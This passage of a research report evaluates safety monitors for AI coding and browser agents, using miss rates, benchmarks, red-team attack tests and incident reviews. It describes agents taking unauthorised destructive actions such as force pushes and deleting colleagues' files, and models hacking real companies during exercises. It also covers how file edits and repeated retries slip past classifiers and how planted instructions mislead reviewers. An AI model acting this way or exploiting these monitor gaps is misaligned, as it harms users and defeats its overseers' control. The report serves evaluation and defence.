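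*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects. Six small vision-language models, which take both images and text, answered questions about medical images and then checked their own answers in a fresh session. On average they accepted 71% of their wrong answers, which is a true conditional miss rate.

The team then had each of the six models check the same set of wrong answers, drawn from all six, without revealing which model had written each one. They adjusted for how lenient each checker was in general and how convincing each model's errors were. Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A model that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70% to 90% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

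Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't fix this. In 79% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. Sending the verdict back for another attempt didn't help much either. After five rounds, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the checker's approval. A monitor that returns refused actions to an AI agent for another try could have the same problem if it shares the agent's blind spots.

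Models can also rate an action as safer when it appears to be their own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate the same code or computer action both as a follow-up in the conversation that produced it and in a new conversation where the user presented it. In one coding test, the area under the curve for telling correct patches from faulty ones was 0.99 in a new conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the rating came as a follow-up, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when they rated it as their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 in the original conversation.

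Neither telling the model that it had written the code nor having it reason more made much difference to the bias, but moving the check to a new conversation largely avoided it. Claude Code's classifier already runs as a separate call, so this bias should not affect it much. But the models in Jin and colleagues' experiment still favoured their own errors when they checked answers in fresh sessions, so a new conversation does not remove a weakness that both calls share.

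### Changing the monitor's model or its evidence

A monitor from another developer should help if shared weaknesses are the problem. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Claude Opus 4.6 most likely wrote all 30. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the work in fresh sessions. One Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%.

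However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The smallest Gemini model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, even though it came from a different company. Song could not confirm that the records of the Claude reviews were unedited model output, which weakens the comparison. Because the errors were planted, the experiment provides little evidence about mistakes that Claude would make on its own.

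Reviewers from different companies found somewhat different errors. Two Claude reviews shared 52% of the errors that either found, while pairs of different models shared 37% to 46%. But different findings are useful only if they are correct. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) compared 24 monitors from nine model lineages and found that the monitors' individual skill mattered more than mixing lineages, which brought no detectable gain.

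The same model can also be a useful monitor if it has new evidence to work from. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several ways to get it. A checker can compare several attempts at the task and investigate where they differ. It can look up one disputed fact or redo one calculation, while the original model had to attend to the whole task. Developers can also give it a list of checks based on past failures, including requirements that every attempt overlooked.

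Jin and colleagues tested a version of this idea. Their model first turned the disagreement between two possible answers into a narrow question about the image. A fresh session then examined the image without seeing either answer, and its response to the question decided the verdict. The extra check caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had previously accepted, but it also rejected 12% of the right ones. The same model performed every step, so the improvement came from asking a better question. A monitor for a coding agent might similarly look up who owns a file before deciding whether the agent may delete it.

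### Cameras, radar and human eyes

Goel and colleagues recount that Robert Geirhos and co-workers devised error consistency in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, and a year later found early signs that networks trained on more data make more humanlike mistakes. If the same were true of road hazards, a better camera system would miss fewer hazards, but a larger share of its misses would be hazards the driver also misses. Recognising objects in pictures differs from spotting a pedestrian at night, though, so the result is only a reason to check whether this happens on the road. Radar does not need daylight, so it should share fewer misses with a driver in the dark, but only road data can show how many fewer.

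Error consistency is a poor measure for this purpose because misses are rare. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of hazards. If their misses are independent, both miss the same 10 hazards in every 100,000, and error consistency is 0. If the radar instead misses 10% of the hazards that the camera misses, both miss the same 100, ten times as many. Error consistency rises only to 0.09, because both sensors still detect nearly all hazards. The radar's miss rate on hazards that the camera misses shows the change directly, rising from 1% to 10%.

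### Measuring one pair

Averages over many systems are a weak guide to how often a particular monitor and primary system will fail together. In Knight and Leveson's data, two programs failed together on about 13 of the million cases on average, but many pairs never did, and versions 8 and 20 did on 323. The experiment's 27 programs formed 351 pairs in which to detect dependence. If a developer had only one pair, with failure rates typical of that experiment, and the two programs failed independently, the developer would expect one joint failure in almost three million cases.

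Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can show that separately built systems fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical software requires. They also argue that the other arguments for independence are too weak to let engineers assume it.

Language-model monitors fail often enough for developers to measure their miss rate, but the results depend on the test cases. Khullar and colleagues also had a monitor rate another model's patches, presented as if the monitor had written them. The area under the curve was 0.99, as high as in a new conversation. It fell to between 0.89 and 0.92 only when the monitor rated patches it had actually written. Developers who tested this monitor on a fixed set of mistakes from another source would therefore have overestimated its performance. They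 need to test it on the primary system's own errors, shown in the same form as in deployment.

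## Tests of agent monitors on labelled actions

To test a monitor for AI agents, developers collect actions that agents have proposed, label each one dangerous or safe, and count how many of each the monitor stops. Anthropic and OpenAI have published such results for their coding agents. Academic researchers who ran their own tests found far higher miss rates. To compare these results, it helps to know which actions each monitor checks and what information it receives.

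### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's current documentation sets out how Claude Code handles each action in auto mode:

1. It applies any fixed rules that the user or their company has set. These can allow an action, block it or require a person's approval. Auto mode suspends rules that would allow any program to run.
2. It approves actions that only read information, as well as edits to files in the working directory, apart from certain protected files.
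3. It sends nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, to the classifier.
4. The classifier's fast stage either clears the action or passes it to the reasoning stage, which makes the final decision.
5. If the decision is to block, the agent receives a reason, usually just the name of the rule that the action broke.

The classifier ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. Besides the user's messages and the agent's commands, it now receives the project's standing instructions, which users keep in a file called CLAUDE.md. It still does not receive the agent's own words or the results of its tool calls.

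Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, and it did worse on a set of dangerous actions from real sessions. Anthropic suspects that the longer transcript was harder to read and gave the agent's framing more influence. When Anthropic left out those inputs and the user's messages too, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

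The classifier is instructed to treat everything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic gives the example of a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise one, but a request to "force-push this branch" does. A few rules, such as the one against sending private data to outsiders, hold even if the user asks for an exception.

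Some newer features give the classifier more evidence without exposing it to text that an attacker could have written. For example, Claude Code itself checks for unsaved work before a command that might discard it, and tells the classifier the result. By default, a narrow rule such as "always allow this test command" lets matching commands skip the classifier, even if the agent adds a destructive option that the rule's author did not foresee. Companies can turn on a setting that sends almost all shell commands to the classifier, but this makes the agent wait more often.

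### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's monitor checks only actions that would reach outside the sandbox. Codex can read, edit and run commands freely inside it, but must ask before it contacts the network, edits files elsewhere or opens a new website. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a second Codex agent answers these requests in place of the user. This reviewer sees the user's messages, the main agent's visible messages, its tool calls and their results, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer also has read-only access to look things up, but rarely uses it.

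If the reviewer refuses an action, Codex tells the main agent not to pursue the same outcome another way. The user can approve one retry, but the reviewer checks that too.

Auto-review therefore has evidence that Anthropic withholds from its classifier, such as a list showing who owns each job on a cluster. The drawback is that text planted in a tool result can reach the reviewer as well as the agent. At launch in April 2026, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. That version rated each request on how clearly the user had authorised it and how much harm it could do.

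### The critic in Chrome

Any web page that Google's browser agent reads may contain text written to hijack it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's response, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic. A planner model reads the page and proposes an action, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping basket. The critic receives a description of the action, but none of the page's unfiltered content, and checks whether the action serves the user's goal. If it doesn't, the critic vetoes the action and gives the planner feedback for a new plan. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

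A variant of the critic checks whether a new site is relevant to the task before the agent opens it. Other checks pause the agent to get the user's consent before purchases, payments and messages. Parker concedes that the critic has less context than the planner but argues that approving or rejecting an action is a simpler job. The design was still in use in August 2026, when *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature. Neither post reports a miss rate or a false-intervention rate, so people outside Google can't tell how well the critic works.

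### Anthropic's results

Anthropic tested the launch version of auto mode on three sets of actions:

| | Real tool calls stopped (10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. The 52 "overeager" actions were attempts by Claude to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised. They are the most informative part of the test because they are the primary system's own errors rather than planted ones. But Anthropic found them in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may miss more often.

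A miss rate of 17% corresponds to 9 of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The fast stage's 6.6% is not a whole number of cases out of 52, which suggests that Anthropic averaged several runs.

Whether the fast stage would be better on its own depends on how often actions are dangerous. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous instead of 1 in 10,000, the break-even point falls from about 7,800 false stops per harm to about 780. The difference between the two miss rates comes from only five or six commands, so allowing for chance, the figure of 780 could be anywhere from about 350 to 2,000.

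In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

### OpenAI's results

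Trębacz and colleagues report Auto-review's recall, the share of dangerous cases that it refuses. Recall was 90.3% for overeager actions, 99.3% for prompt injections (instructions planted in material that the agent reads) and 96.1% on a test called MonitoringBench. The first two sets are synthetic because OpenAI's traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Auto-review therefore missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions, which is hard to compare with Anthropic's 17% miss rate on real ones.

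MonitoringBench also uses an easier standard, since it counts a session as caught if the reviewer would refuse any action in it. If each session contained three dangerous actions, a reviewer with an independent one-in-three chance of missing each would still catch 96% of sessions.

The 99.3% recall covers attacks that try to run an outsider's code, steal secrets or upload data. When the team included attacks that delete or tamper with data, recall fell to 90.2%. The reviewer had allowed most of the extra cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed. If the researchers are right, some of these misses are labelling errors.

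On real traffic, the reviewer refused 0.9% of the requests that users had approved. This rate covers only requests to leave the sandbox, so it is not directly comparable to Claude Code's 0.4%. Refusals made up 0.07% of all Codex actions.

Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review gives no guarantees, and they do not expect monitors of this type ever to give firm ones. Their testers misled it into approving commands. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that is hiding its aims, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

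### AmPermBench

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. One request asks Claude to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". A vaguer version mentions only "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets, and colleagues' jobs are listed alongside the user's.

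The team ran the requests in isolated containers and extracted the 253 actions that changed something. Another Claude model labelled an action dangerous if it affected anything outside a fixed list of permitted targets. A human who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 44.

| | Dangerous, stopped | Dangerous, missed | Safe, stopped | Safe, allowed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Commands that the classifier judged | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
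| File edits that skipped it | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| Total | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 dangerous actions, or 81%. File edits, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier, made up 36.8% of all the actions and included 51 of the dangerous ones. The classifier therefore checked 64% of the dangerous actions. It missed 70.3% of those (64 of 91) and stopped 31.9% of the safe actions it checked.

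Nearly all the dangerous file edits came from the task of deleting stored files. The simulated storage system kept its records in a file inside the project folder, and Claude edited that file when it could not find the usual command for deleting an item. Ji and colleagues stress that Claude was not trying to evade the classifier. The simulation probably exaggerates this gap, because editing a local file does not normally delete anything from real cloud storage. The gap could still matter where project files control live systems, although the edit often takes effect only after a later command, which would reach the classifier.

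Claude Code was stricter when the request concerned production systems rather than development ones. The miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but the share of safe actions it stopped rose from 9% to 35%. A lower threshold for stopping actions would have roughly the same effect, which suggests that the classifier was reacting more to the stakes than to whether the user had authorised the action. Auto mode raised the share of tasks that Claude completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

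### Why 81% does not contradict 17%

The 81% includes file edits that the classifier never judged. Anthropic's 17% covers only actions the classifier judged, so the comparable figure is 70.3%. Chance can't explain the remaining difference, since the interval around 17% extends only to about 30%.

The tests use different mixes of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions had seemed wrong to someone during ordinary work. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so that a forbidden command looks almost exactly like a permitted one. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of plain dangers and 70% of ambiguous ones. If 12% of the dangers in ordinary work are ambiguous, it will miss about 17% of dangers there and 70% on a test made up only of ambiguous ones. Each rate would be correct for its own workload. A company that often gives its agents vague instructions to clean up shared systems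 should expect a rate closer to 70%.

### Limits that the user never stated

Yang and colleagues reran AmPermBench on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. They counted an action as out of scope if it affected a target that the benchmark's answer key did not permit.

| | Out-of-scope actions missed | Authorised actions stopped |
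|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The miss rates are not a fair ranking of the monitors, because each monitor judged a different agent's actions. But no monitor stopped out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Codex's reviewer stopped 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the authorised ones, so on this test its refusals were no use for telling the two apart.

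Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 counted as out of scope because they broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one example, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets without saying whose files. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the monitor sees nothing that states this limit.

This finding is hard to reconcile with Ji and colleagues' description of their labels as a mechanical application of the limits in each request. The monitors are still partly at fault. Under Anthropic's instructions to its classifier, a vague request does not authorise whatever the agent picks, so the classifier should have blocked the deletion of a colleague's files. But the same reasoning would also block the deletion of the user's own files, since the request doesn't mention those either.

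To test whether missing rules caused the errors, Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request that spelled out its limits, for example that Claude may delete only development files that belong to Alex and to the login software. They then gave the monitors the same actions to judge again:

| | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False stops, original request | False stops, limits stated |
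|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The extra sentence reduced both kinds of error, which changing the threshold could not have done, so it made the monitors better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones.

Stronger models did not have this effect. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 82 of Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions, while the smaller Luna model missed 77. OpenAI's experience was different. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both spotting risk and working out what the user wanted. A more powerful model can't recover a rule that nobody wrote down, which may explain the difference. With Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's classifier, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer in the reasoning stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as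 a block. False stops rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 authorised actions.

The experiment also shows that hiding tool results can make a monitor miss more violations. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner's name appears in an earlier tool result. Yang and colleagues gave nine models the same actions to judge under a common procedure. Without the stated limits, adding tool results did not reduce misses overall. With the limits stated, adding them cut misses on job cancellations from 60% to 4%. So the monitor needs both the limits and the facts to apply them to. Anthropic's reason for hiding tool results still stands, because none of these tests included planted instructions in the monitor's input.

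Codex's reviewer sometimes approved actions even after judging that the user had not authorised them. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, and approved 16 of them. Its explanation was usually that the action was small or reversible. The problem is how Codex combines its authorisation and risk ratings, which OpenAI could fix without a better model.

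When the three agents repeated the full tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Clear instructions to the primary system removed the errors the monitor had been letting through. But the added sentences were complete and correct because they came from the answer key. Users writing their own would forget some limits.

Users of Claude Code can put lasting limits in CLAUDE.md, which both the agent and the classifier read. A limit stated only in conversation, such as "don't push", also applies, but Claude Code can drop it when shortening a long transcript. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

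### Apollo Research's pilot

More information also helped against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones auto mode would miss. According to Anthropic, Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work.

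Apollo then tested the new version of auto mode on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across these attacks and the ones shared with Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The unseen attacks are the better evidence, since Anthropic could have fitted its changes to the shared ones. The report gives neither the number of attacks nor the false-intervention rate before and after, so part of the improvement could come from the classifier blocking more actions overall. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything it expects from Claude unprompted and Apollo designed them to find the classifier's weaknesses.

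### Trying again after a refusal

All these miss rates apply to single actions or sessions, but an agent can try again after a refusal. Anthropic calls its approach deny-and-continue: Claude receives the refusal, along with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. If it keeps proposing equally dangerous actions instead, and the classifier misses each with probability $m$ independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts passes is

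$$1-(1-m)^n$$

With a 17% miss rate, three independent attempts have a 43% chance of including at least one miss. This is why Claude Code stops relying on the classifier after three refusals in a row and asks the user instead. Attempts spread out among approved commands don't trigger that limit, so there is also a limit of twenty refusals per session. This second limit offers much less protection, since twenty independent attempts would have a 98% chance of including a miss. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. At Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate for overeager actions, the chance of at least one miss would be 26% in three attempts and 64% in ten.

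Real attempts are not fully independent. If the classifier always gave the same verdict on similar commands, retrying would not raise the agent's chance of getting through above 17%. But verdicts vary, and when Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's classifier judge the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16. An agent can also change its command in response to the reason for a refusal, which could make the next attempt safer or just more likely to pass.

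The limits work only if someone is there to take over. Early versions of Claude Code ended an unattended session when it reached either limit. The current version still blocks the action but lets Claude keep working, so repeated refusals no longer limit how many times it can try.

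## Agents with and without a monitor, in experiments and in use

A monitor's miss rate doesn't show whether users are safer with the monitor than with the alternative. For a coding agent, the alternative is usually a person who approves commands, or no check at all. Most of the evidence comparing these options comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the agents.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

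In the largest experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Anthropic compared their decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

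The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from these figures:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
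| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if each command were a separate case. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few. The most likely explanation is that some cases are harder than others for everyone, which is the explanation Eckhardt and Lee gave for separately written programs.

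If a command could run only when both the classifier and the tester allowed it, the pair would have blocked 943 commands, a gain of 0.6 percentage points over the classifier alone. The gain is small partly because the two missed some of the same commands. But even if their misses had been independent, the testers would have added only 1.5 points, because they approved most of the dangerous commands.

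A person makes a much bigger difference if they can approve commands the classifier has blocked. The testers approved 800 of the 937 blocked commands, so if every block led to an ordinary approval prompt and users responded as the testers did, only 137 would stay blocked. This is relevant to Claude Code, which hands over to the user after repeated blocks. Users would probably look harder at a command if they knew the classifier had just blocked it, but the experiment didn't test that.

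The experiment also gives no false-intervention rate, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Other figures suggest that the classifier is not simply stricter than the testers. It stopped 0.4% of real tool calls in Anthropic's earlier test, and it blocked the planted commands about 220 times as often. Users reject about 3% of ordinary prompts, and the testers rejected the planted commands only four or five times as often. The comparison is rough because the people, the commands and the version of the classifier all differ.

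The testers may have done worse than developers would on their own projects. As professional testers on an artificial project, with none of their own code or data at risk, they had little reason to study each prompt. But people who know they are in an evaluation may take more care than usual.

The experiment's commands were clearly dangerous, which probably favoured the classifier. By contrast, the limits in Ji and colleagues' test were hard to infer from the request, and the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions it judged there. A developer who knows which files belong to a colleague could do better on such cases. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the classifier catches obvious dangers better than a developer who approves commands without paying attention, but it doesn't show that the classifier does better than one who knows the project and reads each command.

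### Approval fatigue

The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, in which case the drop would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

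People do much better when they are looking for danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game in which players decided whether to approve an agent's commands. Over about 40,000 plays, they caught about two-thirds of the threats, roughly five times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. The people and commands were different, but the contrast suggests that much of the testers' poor result was due to inattention rather than an inability to recognise danger. Few developers could stay as suspicious as a player through a whole working day.

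Even a careful reviewer can miss a danger that is not in the command itself. The same article quotes a programmer's comment about the command "npm run build", which runs whatever instructions a project's settings file contains. An agent may already have edited that file without asking anyone. Anyone who looks only at the command would take it for a routine step, and so would a classifier that wasn't shown the earlier edits.

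*Coding With "Enemy"* tested developers on a longer task, each working with one of four AI models that was secretly trying to sabotage the project. According to RDEL's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, 107 developers spent five hours building an online shop while the agent tried to send personal data to an outside address. One group also had a live AI monitor that showed security warnings but didn't block anything, so the study tested people's vigilance rather than an override.

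Without a monitor, many users would have weaker protection than a prompt for every command. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. OpenAI has seen the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found one settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks switched off. A dangerous command covered by such a rule never produces a prompt, so even the testers' 13.6% overstates these users' protection.

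### Attacks on Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to attack coding agents with and without their monitors. Trajectory prepared 72 scenarios in which an agent would come across malicious instructions while doing a task, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have led to harm such as stolen data or financial fraud if the setting had been real. Anthropic published the success rates, from which the counts below follow:

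| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% (137 of 720) | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| Three Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% (about 2 of 2,160) | 0% (0 of 2,160) |

There were 69% fewer successful attacks on Codex with Auto-review. Only two attacks on the Claude models succeeded without auto mode, and none succeeded with it. That difference could easily be chance, so the test gives no real evidence that auto mode helped them. The test also shows how much the primary system matters, because the Claude models without a monitor resisted these attacks far better than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one.

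Even with zero successes in 2,160 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 0.14% if the attempts were all independent. But ten runs of one scenario are likely to end the same way. If they always did, the test would amount to 72 cases per model, and the true rate on new scenarios of the same kind could be as high as 4%.

Even the Codex result doesn't show the effect of the monitor alone. Codex was compared with its Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so the sandbox may have stopped some of the attacks. Auto mode was also compared with having no protections, and besides the monitor it includes a scan of incoming web pages and files that warns Claude about text that looks like an attack.

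Codex's Auto-review missed only 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections in OpenAI's own main test, but in Trajectory's test, 31% as many attacks succeeded with it as without it. Part of the gap may come from differences between the attacks. Another possible reason is that the reviewer reads the same tool results as the main agent, so text that misleads one could mislead the other. The published results don't show how many of the 42 attacks that still succeeded were approved by the reviewer and how many never reached it.

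Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but the test's design limited its influence. Trajectory kept the scenarios from Anthropic and developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results. This may have put the newer Claude models at a disadvantage, since attacks often carry over between related systems, or helped them, if their training had fixed the older model's weaknesses. The figures are a poor basis for ranking the two products as people use them now, because the test left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

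### Records from real sessions

Anthropic studied ordinary use in May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm at or above that level that the user had not explicitly requested.

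These are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto mode ones. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would have the higher overall rate of serious harm if Anthropic's systems flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions.

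Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual review for their most dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks every tool call when a session touches live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same practice for high-stakes changes. Manual sessions would then contain more production-level harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well. Session length could have the opposite effect, since auto mode is meant for long work and a longer session has more chances to go wrong.

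The grading model could also make the same errors as the monitor. Most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined in its earlier test came from wrongly concluding that the user had consented. A grading model that made the same mistake would record the harm as something the user had asked for and leave it out of the 2.4%. This would affect manual sessions less, because the classifier had not selected which actions went ahead. Anthropic doesn't name the grading model or report how often people agreed with it.

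The result still provides some evidence, because the gap appeared at every severity level and was in the same direction as in the tester experiment. To estimate the effect properly, Anthropic could randomly assign the default mode for a large group of new users and count serious harms in all their sessions, including those its systems hadn't flagged.

OpenAI's usage figures measure interruptions but not harm. In its snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review denied 7 of 720 requests and left the user with 3 interruptions instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and note that the proportions depend on the task and sandbox settings.

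The snapshot doesn't show that the 7 denied actions were dangerous or that the 713 approved ones were safe. OpenAI found separately that Auto-review refuses 0.9% of the requests that users approve. At that rate, it would refuse about 6 of 720 requests even if users would have approved them all, and it refused 7. Users approve some dangerous requests, so a few of these refusals may still have prevented harm.

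The same problem affects a figure from Gusto, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-intervention rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 safe commands would have about a 10% chance of at least one false intervention, if false interventions occurred independently. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that the rare blocks made sense. A sample of the blocked commands, judged by people who know the projects, would be better evidence.

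In auto mode, Claude also runs nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Vorwerck. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning, after it had worked until 5 a.m. Agents would have to propose almost eight times as many dangerous commands to cancel out auto mode's advantage over manual approval, at the catch rates in the tester experiment, and longer stretches without interruption do not imply that large an increase in total work. But nobody is watching during those stretches when the classifier misses something, so an overnight error can go uncorrected until morning.

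### Incidents beyond the tests

Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that soon after auto mode became the default, an outside security researcher, Johann Rehberger, got harmful code past the monitor in a claimed 80% of attempts. In a few runs, auto mode then blocked Claude's attempt to shut the code down. The agent had not followed planted instructions, so the attack differed from those in Trajectory's test and doesn't contradict the zero reported there, but it does show how little that result covers. When Anthropic first published the result, Willison asked for more independent confirmation, while accepting that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts.

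The blocked cleanup is a false intervention of the worst kind, because once malware is running, doing nothing lets the harm continue.

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several Claude models, running without auto mode, had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Researchers replayed three of the incidents for Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) to see which actions auto mode would have blocked. They restarted the models after some of the blocks, but only a limited number of times.

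| | Actions auto mode would have blocked | What the model did after a block |
|---|---:|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried a similar action, which auto mode blocked again |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Usually stopped attacking the real company |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped the first two attacks but might not have prevented harm in the third. The model rarely continued after a block, so an override at the right moment would probably have worked in the third case. Anthropic suspects that this session looked too much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode is told to allow.

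This looks like a common-mode failure. The model attacked because it falsely believed that everything was part of an exercise, and the same belief would have led the monitor to approve the attack. Handing the decision to a person might not have helped, since the people who ran the exercise also thought it was cut off from the internet.

Stricter monitors would have stopped all three attacks. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which normally prevent customers from using Claude for hacking, flagged each session almost immediately after processing the instructions. But they would also flag a properly isolated exercise. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers or auto mode in cybersecurity evaluations because they raise so many false alarms, so neither was in use where the models did harm. Anthropic has since built monitors that block attempts to escape a test environment, and reports that they reliably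 catch the behaviour in these incidents. Since it built them after the incidents, new cases would be a better test.

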